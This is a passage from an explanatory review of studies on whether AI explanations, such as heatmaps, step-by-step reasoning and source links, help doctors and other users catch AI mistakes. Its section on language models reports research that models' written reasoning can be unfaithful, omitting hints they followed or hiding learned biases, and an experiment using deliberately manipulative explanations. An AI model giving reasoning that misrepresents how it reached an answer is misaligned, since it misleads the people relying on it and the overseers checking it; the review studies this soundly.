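The sound model improved diagnoses a little, but the biased one made them much worse, mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose conditions the patients did not have. Heatmaps did not reliably protect against this harm. They reduced it by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have removed more than half of it, but the study rules out full protection.

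This result matters because the researchers had tried to make the fault obvious. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased models' heatmaps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the patient's condition. For example, they could mark signs of low bone density, which indicate a patient's age but not whether the patient has pneumonia. Fok and Weld had considered such cases among the rare ones in which a feature attribution exposes a mistake.

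The cost-benefit account does not easily explain why the heatmaps failed, since glancing at one takes little effort and could have kept clinicians from following a bad prediction. But they first had to understand what the colours meant. A clinician might assume that the model had found something subtle in the marked area, much as some people with the clear apartment model overlooked its absurd price for a third bathroom. A clinician who distrusted the prediction still had to work out the diagnosis without the model's help.

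Some evidence suggests that radiologists understand heatmaps no better than these participants, whose main work is not reading X-rays. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a poor explanation program did not cause the failure.

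### Neurosurgeons reading brain scans

Ud Din and colleagues also report a 2024 study by Jin and colleagues, in which 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The gain from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further 0.8-point gain from the heatmap was not.

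When neurosurgeons changed their answer because of the heatmap, the change was wrong 31% of the time. If the whole gain of 0.8 points came from these changes, the neurosurgeons changed their answer in about 2% of all decisions. So the heatmaps seem to have made no difference to most decisions, and to have helped slightly more often than they misled.

The neurosurgeon study also shows how easily a review can overstate the benefit of explanations. Ud Din and colleagues found 34 studies with an explicit measure of diagnostic decisions and counted 23 as showing a positive effect. They included the neurosurgeon study because of its rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but 5.2 of those six percentage points came with the prediction alone, and adding the explanation brought only the other 0.8.

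More detailed explanations can make clinicians less accurate. In a breast-cancer study by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians were most accurate with the simplest form of AI advice. Their accuracy fell as the researchers added confidence scores and marked the tumour's location in increasing detail.

Results with other kinds of explanation are more encouraging. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which similar past cases raised the accuracy of 16 doctors from 78.8% to 80.9%. This fits the earlier finding that similar cases helped people judge incomes and professions, but both studies were small.

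### Do less experienced doctors gain more?

Experience could make an explanation more or less useful. Beginners have more to learn from it, and diagnosing alone takes them more effort. Experts need less help but can better judge whether the explanation is right. A dermatologist who knows what grey patterns look like can quickly check whether a lesion has them, while someone who doesn't know has to trust the AI.

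Two studies differ on whether more experienced dermatologists gain more from explanations. In the 2024 study, those with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained slightly more (a correlation of 0.2, P = 0.03). Those who rarely used it were the most accurate group with the AI's diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. In the 2025 study, experience was not significantly correlated with the gain (−0.08, P = 0.55). The results may differ because the 2024 study measured how often doctors used dermoscopy, while the 2025 study measured their years in dermatology, and a doctor can practise for many years but seldom use dermoscopy.

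Evidence from other fields is mixed too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. In the study of similar cases by Cabitza and colleagues, specialists benefited most.

The studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of explanation. A list of technical features helps only someone who knows the terms, whereas a mark showing where to look could help a beginner more. This is a guess, because no study described here tested both kinds of explanation on both beginners and experts.

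In the 2025 study, more experienced dermatologists spent less effort, making fewer fixations per image with or without explanations. If an expert can diagnose a lesion at a glance, an explanation can save little effort, as with the highlighted paths in easy mazes.

### How high stakes change the calculation

In the cost-benefit account, high stakes should make almost any useful check worthwhile. A one-minute check that raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by one percentage point is worth doing if a wrong diagnosis does more harm than losing 100 minutes of the doctor's time, and a missed melanoma clearly does. If doctors still fail to catch the AI's mistakes, it is probably because the check does not work, they have no time for it, or they do not realise they need it.

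Even an explanation designed by dermatologists may be easy to check only when the diagnosis is melanoma. To check a melanoma diagnosis, a doctor can look for the named features in the outlined areas. A diagnosis of a mole depends mostly on the absence of melanoma features, so the doctor has to search the whole lesion, which is about as much work as diagnosing it from scratch. In the 2024 study, doctors who agreed with the AI trusted it more when its reasons matched their own, but only for melanomas. This may be because mole diagnoses are harder to check, but Chanda and colleagues suggest it is because many doctors disliked the label "melanoma simulator", the AI's most common explanation for moles.

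Kraft and colleagues had eight sleep specialists mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings. When the specialists used an AI to review their finished work, one that showed its reasons improved their detection of these events by a median of about 30% over one that did not. But reviewing this way took longer than having the AI's help from the start, and most of the specialists preferred the faster method. This suggests that experts, too, sometimes give up accuracy to save time, though a study of eight people is weak evidence.

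Vignettes can only partly test the effect of high stakes, because no patient is at risk. Participants in the dermatology studies were offered credit as collaborators, but nothing extra for correct answers. Pride and professional habits may have made them careful, but we do not know whether they were as careful as they would be with a patient. Time pressure in clinics also makes checking harder, so results there could differ in either direction.

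Vignette scores can also miss what matters to patients. In the 2024 study, doctors could choose "melanoma", "nevus (leave in)" or "nevus (excise)", but the analysis treated both nevus (mole) options as the same diagnosis. A doctor who chose "nevus (excise)" for a melanoma was therefore marked wrong, although the patient would have had it removed. Balanced accuracy also gives the same weight to missing a melanoma as to mistaking a mole for one.

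The mix of cases is artificial as well. Half the lesions in both dermatology studies were melanomas, while most lesions in a clinic are clearly benign. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, half the AI predictions came from a biased model. Doctors who rarely see an AI make a mistake have less reason to check it, so they might catch even fewer errors in practice. By contrast, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only cases where the advice was correct, so any explanation that made clinicians accept more advice would have looked helpful.

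Only four of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed tested explanations in clinical practice or something close to it. In one, 45 emergency doctors received an AI's readings of chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, with heatmaps, and did not change their diagnoses. In another, doctors at three centres graded narrowed neck arteries better with the help of an explainable AI. Ud Din and colleagues found no randomised trial in clinical care and almost no measurement of patient outcomes.

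## Written explanations from language models

The classifiers in the medical studies came with heatmaps, outlined features or similar past cases. A language model can instead write an argument for its answer, and most do so without being asked. The argument is often a chain of thought, a series of written steps leading to the answer. A doctor can follow it without learning what the colours on a heatmap mean. But a language model can write as fluent an argument for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one, and the written steps may have little to do with how the model produced the diagnosis.

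### Plausible, faithful and useful

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer, and useful if it helps people do something, such as make more accurate decisions. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful or useful.

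Researchers often test faithfulness by cutting the written reasoning short or inserting a mistake, which should usually change the answer if the written steps produced it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises experiments in which the answer often stayed the same. In other experiments, researchers added a hint towards a particular answer to the question, and models followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. The results vary, and *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

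Unfaithful reasoning also occurs in response to ordinary requests. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a short story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time. Its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit, but the researchers present this as an example of reasoning that leaves out the real cause.

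Whether a written explanation must reflect how the model reached its answer depends on what the reader wants to check. A reader can check a worked maths solution directly, however the model produced it. But *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model may write plausible legal reasoning that hides a bias it learned in training. A lawyer who puts more effort into checking that reasoning will not find the bias, because the text does not contain it.

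### Radiologists with GPT-4

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most encouraging results for written reasoning. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The cases came from a medical journal's diagnostic quiz, but the radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

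The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three outputs from GPT-4. One output gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. Another gave a differential diagnosis, which here was a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each. The third gave step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct any errors in the outputs.

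| | No AI | Diagnosis only | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length of output | – | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| AI's first diagnosis right | – | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | – | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| P-value for the gain | – | 0.150 | 0.446 | 0.001 |

Radiologists shown the AI's step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those shown only a diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2, P = 0.040). This is the more relevant comparison, although some of the diagnosis-only outputs contained a brief reason or restated the case. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the AI's mistakes.

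### Better reasoning or better diagnoses?

The groups received diagnoses of different accuracy because GPT-4 produced a new answer for each format. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. That one-case difference could account for much of a 7.2-point gain.

According to the published acceptance rates, radiologists shown only GPT-4's diagnoses accepted about 89% of the correct ones. GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists, so this group was right on at most about a third of the cases GPT-4 got wrong. If GPT-4 got one more case in 20 right, and that case was typical, the group's accuracy would rise by roughly between 5 × (0.89 − 0.33) = 2.8 points and 5 × 0.89 = 4.4 points.

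Spitzer and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways and got different results. In a regression that controlled for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over a bare diagnosis, with odds of a correct diagnosis about 1.7 times as high (P = 0.016). But when they kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect of step-by-step reasoning.

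Neither check is decisive. The regression uses all the cases, but only a few of them distinguish the effect of the format from that of the advice's quality, so it relies on a statistical model to separate the two. It also adjusts for mistakes in the reasoning, although such mistakes are part of what a doctor gets with this format. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the format's advantage over a bare diagnosis was no longer significant at the 5% level (P = 0.081).

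The matched comparison is fairer but leaves little data. Radiologists scored 77.6% on the matched cases without AI, 89.6% with a diagnosis only, 95.8% with five diagnoses and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. These percentages are consistent with a comparison of only eight cases. The 4.4-point advantage of reasoning over a diagnosis alone could be chance, but a real advantage of that size would also be hard to detect. The high scores suggest that the AI was right on nearly all the matched cases. If so, the comparison cannot test whether reasoning helps doctors catch the AI's mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues also note that the matched comparison excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference.

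The acceptance rates are more informative on that point. The paper reports them separately for right and wrong explanations. The next table combines them, using the group sizes to convert each percentage to a number of cases.

| | Diagnosis only | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 28.3% | 30.4% |
| Accuracy gained from accepting right diagnoses | 0.75 × 88.9% = 66.7% | 0.80 × 92.4% = 73.9% |

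The 7.2-point difference in the last row is the whole advantage of step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning received more correct diagnoses from the AI and accepted a slightly larger share of them. They accepted wrong diagnoses about as often as the group without reasoning, so these figures do not support the claim that the reasoning helped them notice errors. The comparison is rough because the AI was wrong on five cases in one format and four in the other.

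The results support the claim better when the comparison is with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the list accepted 63–80% of the wrong diagnoses at the top of it, depending on whether the explanation was right. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. Under the cost-benefit account, many doctors may instead settle for the first diagnosis because checking all five takes too much work. The experiment does not distinguish between these two possibilities.

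Radiologists also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation contained errors (94.0%) than when it did not (90.8%). They may have recognised the diagnosis from the image and paid little attention to the steps. For an expert, checking a diagnosis against the scan may take less effort than checking 189 words of argument, so the explanation may not necessarily make the diagnosis easier to verify.

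The study is good evidence that asking this model for step-by-step reasoning led to better final diagnoses, but much weaker evidence that reading the reasoning improved the doctors' judgment. A cleaner experiment would give both groups of doctors the same diagnoses from the model and show the reasoning to only one group.

### More persuasive arguments

Marusich and colleagues came close to this design in their experiment on students and incomes. They prompted GPT-4o for a plain explanation, a persuasive one and an extremely persuasive one, and used only cases for which it made the same prediction under all three prompts. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language. They were about as long and as hard to read as the others, so length and reading difficulty are unlikely to explain the results.

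The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people rely on the AI more and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not reliably differ among the four conditions (p = 0.44). People followed the AI reliably more often with plain explanations than with predictions alone (p = 0.03), but the increase was smaller with persuasive explanations and seemed to shrink further with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because participants found the exaggeration unconvincing.

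In an exploratory analysis, participants who saw only the predictions followed correct ones more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. Explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of correct ones. Participants got feedback after each decision, so they could have learned that a good argument did not guarantee a correct prediction, but twenty decisions may have been too few.

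The experiment also makes it less likely that people were misled because they skipped the explanations to save time. The text appeared word by word, and participants could not answer until it was complete, so they could still have ignored it but would have saved no time.

Extremely persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide, without making their decisions more accurate. The timer started only when the whole text was on the screen, so the delay does not include the time the text took to appear. The researchers did not establish what people were doing during the delay, but people may have been rereading the argument or trying to reconcile it with the student's record.

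A written argument can do little to make the prediction easier to verify in this task. A reader can confirm from the record that a student studies five to ten hours a week and has never failed a class, but those facts do not settle whether the student passed. However well written, the argument adds no evidence about the result.

Used-car prices present the same difficulty. A reader can verify that a car has low mileage and a clean interior, but must also know what similar cars cost to judge whether the price is fair. This may be why explanations in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues raised accuracy without helping people reject wrong verdicts. Mishra and colleagues likewise suggest that their explanations described how the system reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car.

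Their participants had to look at each car for at least 20 seconds, so accepting the AI's verdict at once saved them little time. They still accepted about six in ten of its wrong verdicts, so impatience cannot be the whole explanation. Many participants probably could not tell a fair price from a high one, and more effort might not have helped them. They rejected a right verdict in 20.8% of all decisions and a wrong one in 9.7%, so disagreeing with the AI introduced more than twice as many mistakes as it removed.

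### What a source costs to check

A language model can also link to its sources, which gives the reader evidence from outside the model. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and the participants ended up agreeing with nine of those wrong answers. To decide whether to rely on ChatGPT, they looked for explanations, contradictions and sources.

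Kim and colleagues then tested these cues in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of them incorrectly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants received no feedback. The last column below averages people's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

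| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made participants more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Participants did poorly overall because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Without explanations or sources, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because the wrong ones sounded more plausible.

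The best format depends on how accurate the AI is. If the same acceptance rates held with an AI that was right 80% of the time, people's accuracy would be 58.1% with answers only, 66.0% with explanations, 65.1% with sources and 68.5% with both. Explanations alone would do slightly better than sources alone, even though people accepted far more wrong answers with explanations.

This experiment gives an unusually direct estimate of how much time verification takes. People who clicked on at least one source spent an average of 2.11 minutes on the question and were 60.1% accurate, compared with 1.08 minutes and 49.2% for those who had sources but did not click. If clicking caused the whole difference, about one extra minute raised accuracy by 11 percentage points.

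Participants earned roughly 25 cents a minute and nothing extra for a right answer. At that rate, a right answer would have to be worth about $2.30 to them before the extra minute was worth spending. The 189 of 308 participants who never clicked on a source may therefore have behaved sensibly in cost-benefit terms. But 45 people clicked on every question that had sources, so some of them must have cared about more than the payment.

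The estimate is rough because people chose whether to click. Those who did may have been more careful anyway, which would exaggerate the benefit of checking. They may also have clicked on the questions they found hardest, which would hide some of that benefit.

Participants who clicked on a source still accepted Theta's answer 63% of the time when it was wrong. The sources were real and relevant, and the links saved participants the work of finding them. But participants still had to read the sources, find the fact they needed, and notice that it contradicted the AI.

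Sources may also have influenced people who never opened them. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible and that missing links were a warning sign. Judging an answer by whether it has links takes almost no effort, but it works only if the AI supplies links more often when it is right. In this experiment, the AI supplied them equally often with right and wrong answers.

Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach in their fact-checking experiment by having the documents behind each verdict open on the same page. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. The difference from Kim and colleagues' results fits the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort. But the tasks also differed. Warren and colleagues asked participants whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, which encourages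 checking.

Warren and colleagues chose that wording because of what happened in early trials. When they asked people to decide whether a claim was true, the participants often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The problem was apparently easy enough to solve from the evidence that they had little use for advice, just as people hardly needed an explanation in the easy mazes.

In both experiments, people may have relied on the written explanation instead of checking the answer. The drop in checking was clear in the fact-checking task, where fewer people opened all the documents when they had an explanation. With Theta's answers, the share who clicked on a source was 28.2% without an explanation and 25.0% with one, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.086). But people were much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when they had an explanation. For right answers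 without sources, the share who wrote one fell from 71.4% to 28.2%. An explanation can reduce checking by satisfying people, even if it gives them no better reason to accept the answer.

### Mistakes that readers can find

Some explanations contain signs that the answer is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. A reader could notice that 213 is only about half of 430.

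People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanations were contradictory, compared with 83.3% when they were consistent. The contradictions probably helped because they made the answers easier to check, much as the path through a wall did in the mazes. The researchers did not add the contradictions, so the questions with contradictory explanations may also have differed in other ways.

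In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted different kinds of mistake in step-by-step reasoning. They showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation, an AI's moral verdict and the AI's reasoning. They then asked each person whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
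| Missing step or fact | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

The effort needed to check for each kind of error helps explain the pattern. A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by comparing a sentence with the picture. To find an omission, the reader has to work out what the argument should have included, which is closer to solving the problem alone. Doctors face a similar difficulty when an AI classifies a skin lesion as a mole because it found no signs of melanoma. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common mistake in unaltered reasoning from six models, so the errors people find hardest to see may also be the most common.

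Compared with neutral wording, confident phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds that people reported an error by about two fifths. The estimate combines sound and flawed reasoning, so people may have become less willing to report any error, whether or not it was real. Confident wording did not noticeably change how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system.

These participants were asked directly about errors. Chatbot users usually are not, and might notice even fewer. However, moral verdicts are partly a matter of opinion, and people may scrutinise reasoning more closely when a wrong answer has practical consequences.

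The format of the reasoning may affect how easily people find a mistake. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 people recruited from university classes in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* Each person looked for planted errors in six versions of GPT-5's solution to one problem. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of the correct solutions. With a format that stated a plan before carrying it out, they found 57.1% of the faulty steps and reported errors in 19.2% of the correct solutions.

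Still, more participants chose the planned format as their favourite (26%) than chose plain steps (22%). This is another reason not to judge explanations by how much people like them, although the difference is only two people. The evidence on finding errors is also limited. The 95.5% figure probably represents 21 successes out of 22, and participants could compare different versions of the same solution, which a user with a single answer cannot do.

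## What the pooled results show

Many experiments on explanations are too small to detect a modest benefit, and their results conflict. A meta-analysis combines such experiments into one estimate. Because the experiments use different tasks and scales, the analyst first converts each result to a standardized effect size, usually Hedges' g:

g = (average score with explanations − average score without) ÷ standard deviation of individual scores

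The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. A small correction prevents overestimates of the effect in tiny studies. The analyst averages the values of g, giving more weight to the more precise experiments, which are mostly the larger ones. A g of 0 means both groups did equally well, and a negative g means people did worse with explanations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

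### What explanations add to predictions

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Every study scored people's decisions as right or wrong. Each also gave different kinds of help to different people, which avoids the practice effects that complicate the dermatology studies. Haag excluded experiments in which people guessed what the AI would predict.

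People who saw predictions with explanations did much better than people who had no help (g = 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). They did only slightly better than people who saw predictions without explanations (g = 0.09, interval 0.01 to 0.16).

Converting these figures to percentage points requires an assumption about the spread of scores. If everyone in an experiment makes 20 decisions and has a 75% chance of getting each one right, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A g of 0.52 is then a gain of 5.2 points, and a g of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points, or about one more right decision in every 110. Real participants also differ in ability, so the spread may be wider. If the standard deviation is 15 points, explanations add about 1.4 points.

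The example also shows a weakness of g: it depends on how many decisions each person makes. If each person made 80 decisions instead of 20, luck would matter less and the standard deviation would halve. The same gain in accuracy would then give a g twice as large.

An experiment needs roughly 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a g of 0.09. Bansal and colleagues had about 100 in each group, so they had little chance of detecting an effect that small. Many experiments without a significant benefit could therefore mean that explanations do nothing or that they help very slightly.

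### Weaker studies, larger benefits

Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. The main concern was that researchers had not described how they assigned people to groups, or had not tested whether the groups were alike at the start. Some had also excluded participants after assigning them. The table covers only the comparison with predictions alone and again assumes a spread of 10 points.

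| Studies | Hedges' g | Gain in accuracy | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.9 points | 0.02 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | 0.5 points | 0.38 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | 1.1 points | 0.02 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 2.8 points | < 0.01 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | 0.7 points | 0.06 |

Studies with a higher risk of bias found larger benefits from explanations, and chance would rarely produce differences this large (p = 0.02). Only four of the 33 studies had a high risk, and they may have differed from the others in other ways. Without them, the interval for the average benefit runs from −0.01 to 0.15, which includes zero, so the evidence for any average benefit depends partly on the weakest studies.

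The same flaws do not seem to explain why people decide better with an AI's help than without it. In the comparison with unaided people, studies at low risk of bias found a larger effect (0.62) than those with some concerns (0.37), although that difference could be due to chance.

The interval around 0.09 may also be too narrow. Haag's estimate comes from 68 comparisons, and often several come from one experiment with the same task and AI. Haag divided the prediction-only group among these comparisons but otherwise treated them as independent.

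Even if the gain of 0.9 points is real, it may come from people accepting more of the AI's answers rather than judging them better. If an AI is right 80% of the time, an explanation that makes people accept 1.5 percentage points more of its answers, right and wrong alike, raises accuracy by 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.9 points. Haag could not test whether explanations helped more with more accurate AIs, because too few studies reported the necessary figures or varied enough.

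### Kinds of explanation and an earlier estimate

Haag found no significant difference among kinds of explanation (p = 0.49). The pooled effect was 0.11 for feature attributions (interval 0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for similar examples (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations (−0.26 to 0.21).

This is weak evidence that the kind of explanation makes no difference. The interval for similar examples includes both a gain of 2.7 points and a loss of 1.4, so it is compatible with the encouraging results from small studies of such examples. The interval for feature attributions is much narrower, which means they supply most of the evidence in the pool. The counterfactual group is also mixed, because it includes the if-then rules that Alufaisan and colleagues used, which state what keeps a prediction the same rather than what would change it.

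Haag interprets the result through cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits the task. Otherwise, they have to do extra mental work to use it. On this view, the same kind of explanation can help in one task and hinder in another, as the cost-benefit account also implies.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had found a similar average from only nine articles. Explanations improved on predictions alone by 0.07, but with 999 observations the interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30. The later estimate is more precise but does not independently confirm the earlier one, because the two analyses share some studies.

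Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74, the range in which the true effect of a new study would probably fall. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, adding explanations in a new setting could plausibly lower it by six points or raise it by seven. This range is more useful to a designer with a particular task in mind than the average effect, which is close to zero.

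### When the AI is the better partner

A different question is whether people and an AI together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most involved decisions, and about a tenth involved creating something, such as text.

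On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who kept the procedure and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

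| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at deciding when to trust the AI. Under the cost-benefit account, they would also be able to check an answer with little effort. For example, someone who knows what a heron looks like can quickly reject a wrong label, but rereading a fake review does little to help someone who can't recognise one. The experiment did not test either idea.

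People and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, whether or not the AI's predictions were explained. The pooled effect was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

The evidence for that advice is weaker than it looks, because the two averages come mostly from different experiments, with different tasks and AIs. Each average also has a margin of error of about 0.2, so a modest benefit or harm from explanations could go undetected. Haag's comparison of groups within the same experiment is a better test of the effect of explanations.

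A newer analysis covers generative AI, such as language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for studies, read them and extract the results, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers had not measured how the AI did alone.

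In this analysis, people improved more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). This is not evidence that the explanations caused the larger gain. The gain is measured against people working without AI, so it includes the benefit of the AI's answers, and the experiments with explanations may have used better AIs or easier tasks. The researchers treat the result as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

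### Does outcome feedback make explanations useful?

People who never learn whether their decisions were right have little chance to find out when an explanation is misleading. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that this lack of feedback explained the poor results in the 2024 meta-analysis. They checked which of its 74 studies had given participants outcome feedback. A typical participant had made about 30 decisions in one session without feedback.

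The next table gives their estimates of how people and AI together compared with the better partner. The ranges are 95% credible intervals.

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Berger and colleagues found that feedback was associated with a large improvement when the AI gave explanations, but found no evidence that it mattered when the AI gave none. They propose that an explanation directs people's attention to the relevant facts and that people then learn from feedback how much weight to give them. For example, someone judging reviews might learn that the AI is wrong whenever it highlights praise in a sarcastic sentence. Feedback could also help people estimate how often the AI is wrong, and therefore how much checking is worthwhile.

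This idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none varied whether participants received it. The comparison is therefore between different experiments, and other differences between them could explain the result. The interval for explanations with feedback also includes zero. Only three of the ten studies tracked how people's use of the AI changed from one decision to the next, which is where learning should appear.

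The list of studies that combined feedback with explanations includes only five publications, one of which reports Bansal and colleagues' experiments on reviews and law-school questions. These experiments matched the AI's accuracy to its users', which makes it easier for the two together to outperform either alone, with or without explanations. A positive figure for such a study means that people and AI worked well together, but not that the explanations helped.

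Experiments that gave everyone feedback are more informative about explanations if they also had a prediction-only condition. Bansal and colleagues and Alufaisan and colleagues made this comparison and found no reliable gain from explanations. Marusich and colleagues also found none when the explanations were written arguments. Feedback was evidently not enough to make those explanations useful, though it might take more than 20 or 50 decisions to do so.

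### An experiment that varied feedback

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues randomly assigned both feedback and explanations. Participants estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. The information they received included how the two people in each couple had rated each other on qualities such as sincerity and attractiveness. Participants first judged 12 couples on their own, two of them for practice, and then revised each estimate after seeing the AI's.

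Some participants saw no explanation, some saw a chart of the facts that most influenced the AI's predictions overall, and others saw a chart of the facts that influenced its prediction for that couple. After each revision, half of each group learned whether the couple had matched. Participants earned more money for better estimates. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 800 people from one online panel and 711 from another.

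Feedback reduced the error in people's final estimates by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.05 in the second, though the second reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.37). Neither kind of explanation reliably reduced error in either experiment, and the researchers found no sign that explanations worked better with feedback.

Feedback had a clearer effect on how closely people followed the AI. In both experiments it made them give the AI's advice more weight, but it also made them more erratic. Sometimes people overshot the AI's estimate, for example by moving from 40% to 80% after seeing the AI's 60%. The share of revisions that overshot rose from 8.5% without feedback to 21.3% with it, and the share that moved away from the AI's estimate rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People often went against the AI after following it on an earlier couple and learning that their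 own first estimate had been better.

That reaction is understandable but often mistaken. If an AI correctly gives a couple a 70% chance of matching, there is still a 30% chance that they won't, so a person learns very little about the AI from one such result. With only ten scored couples, participants had few chances to tell bad advice from bad luck.

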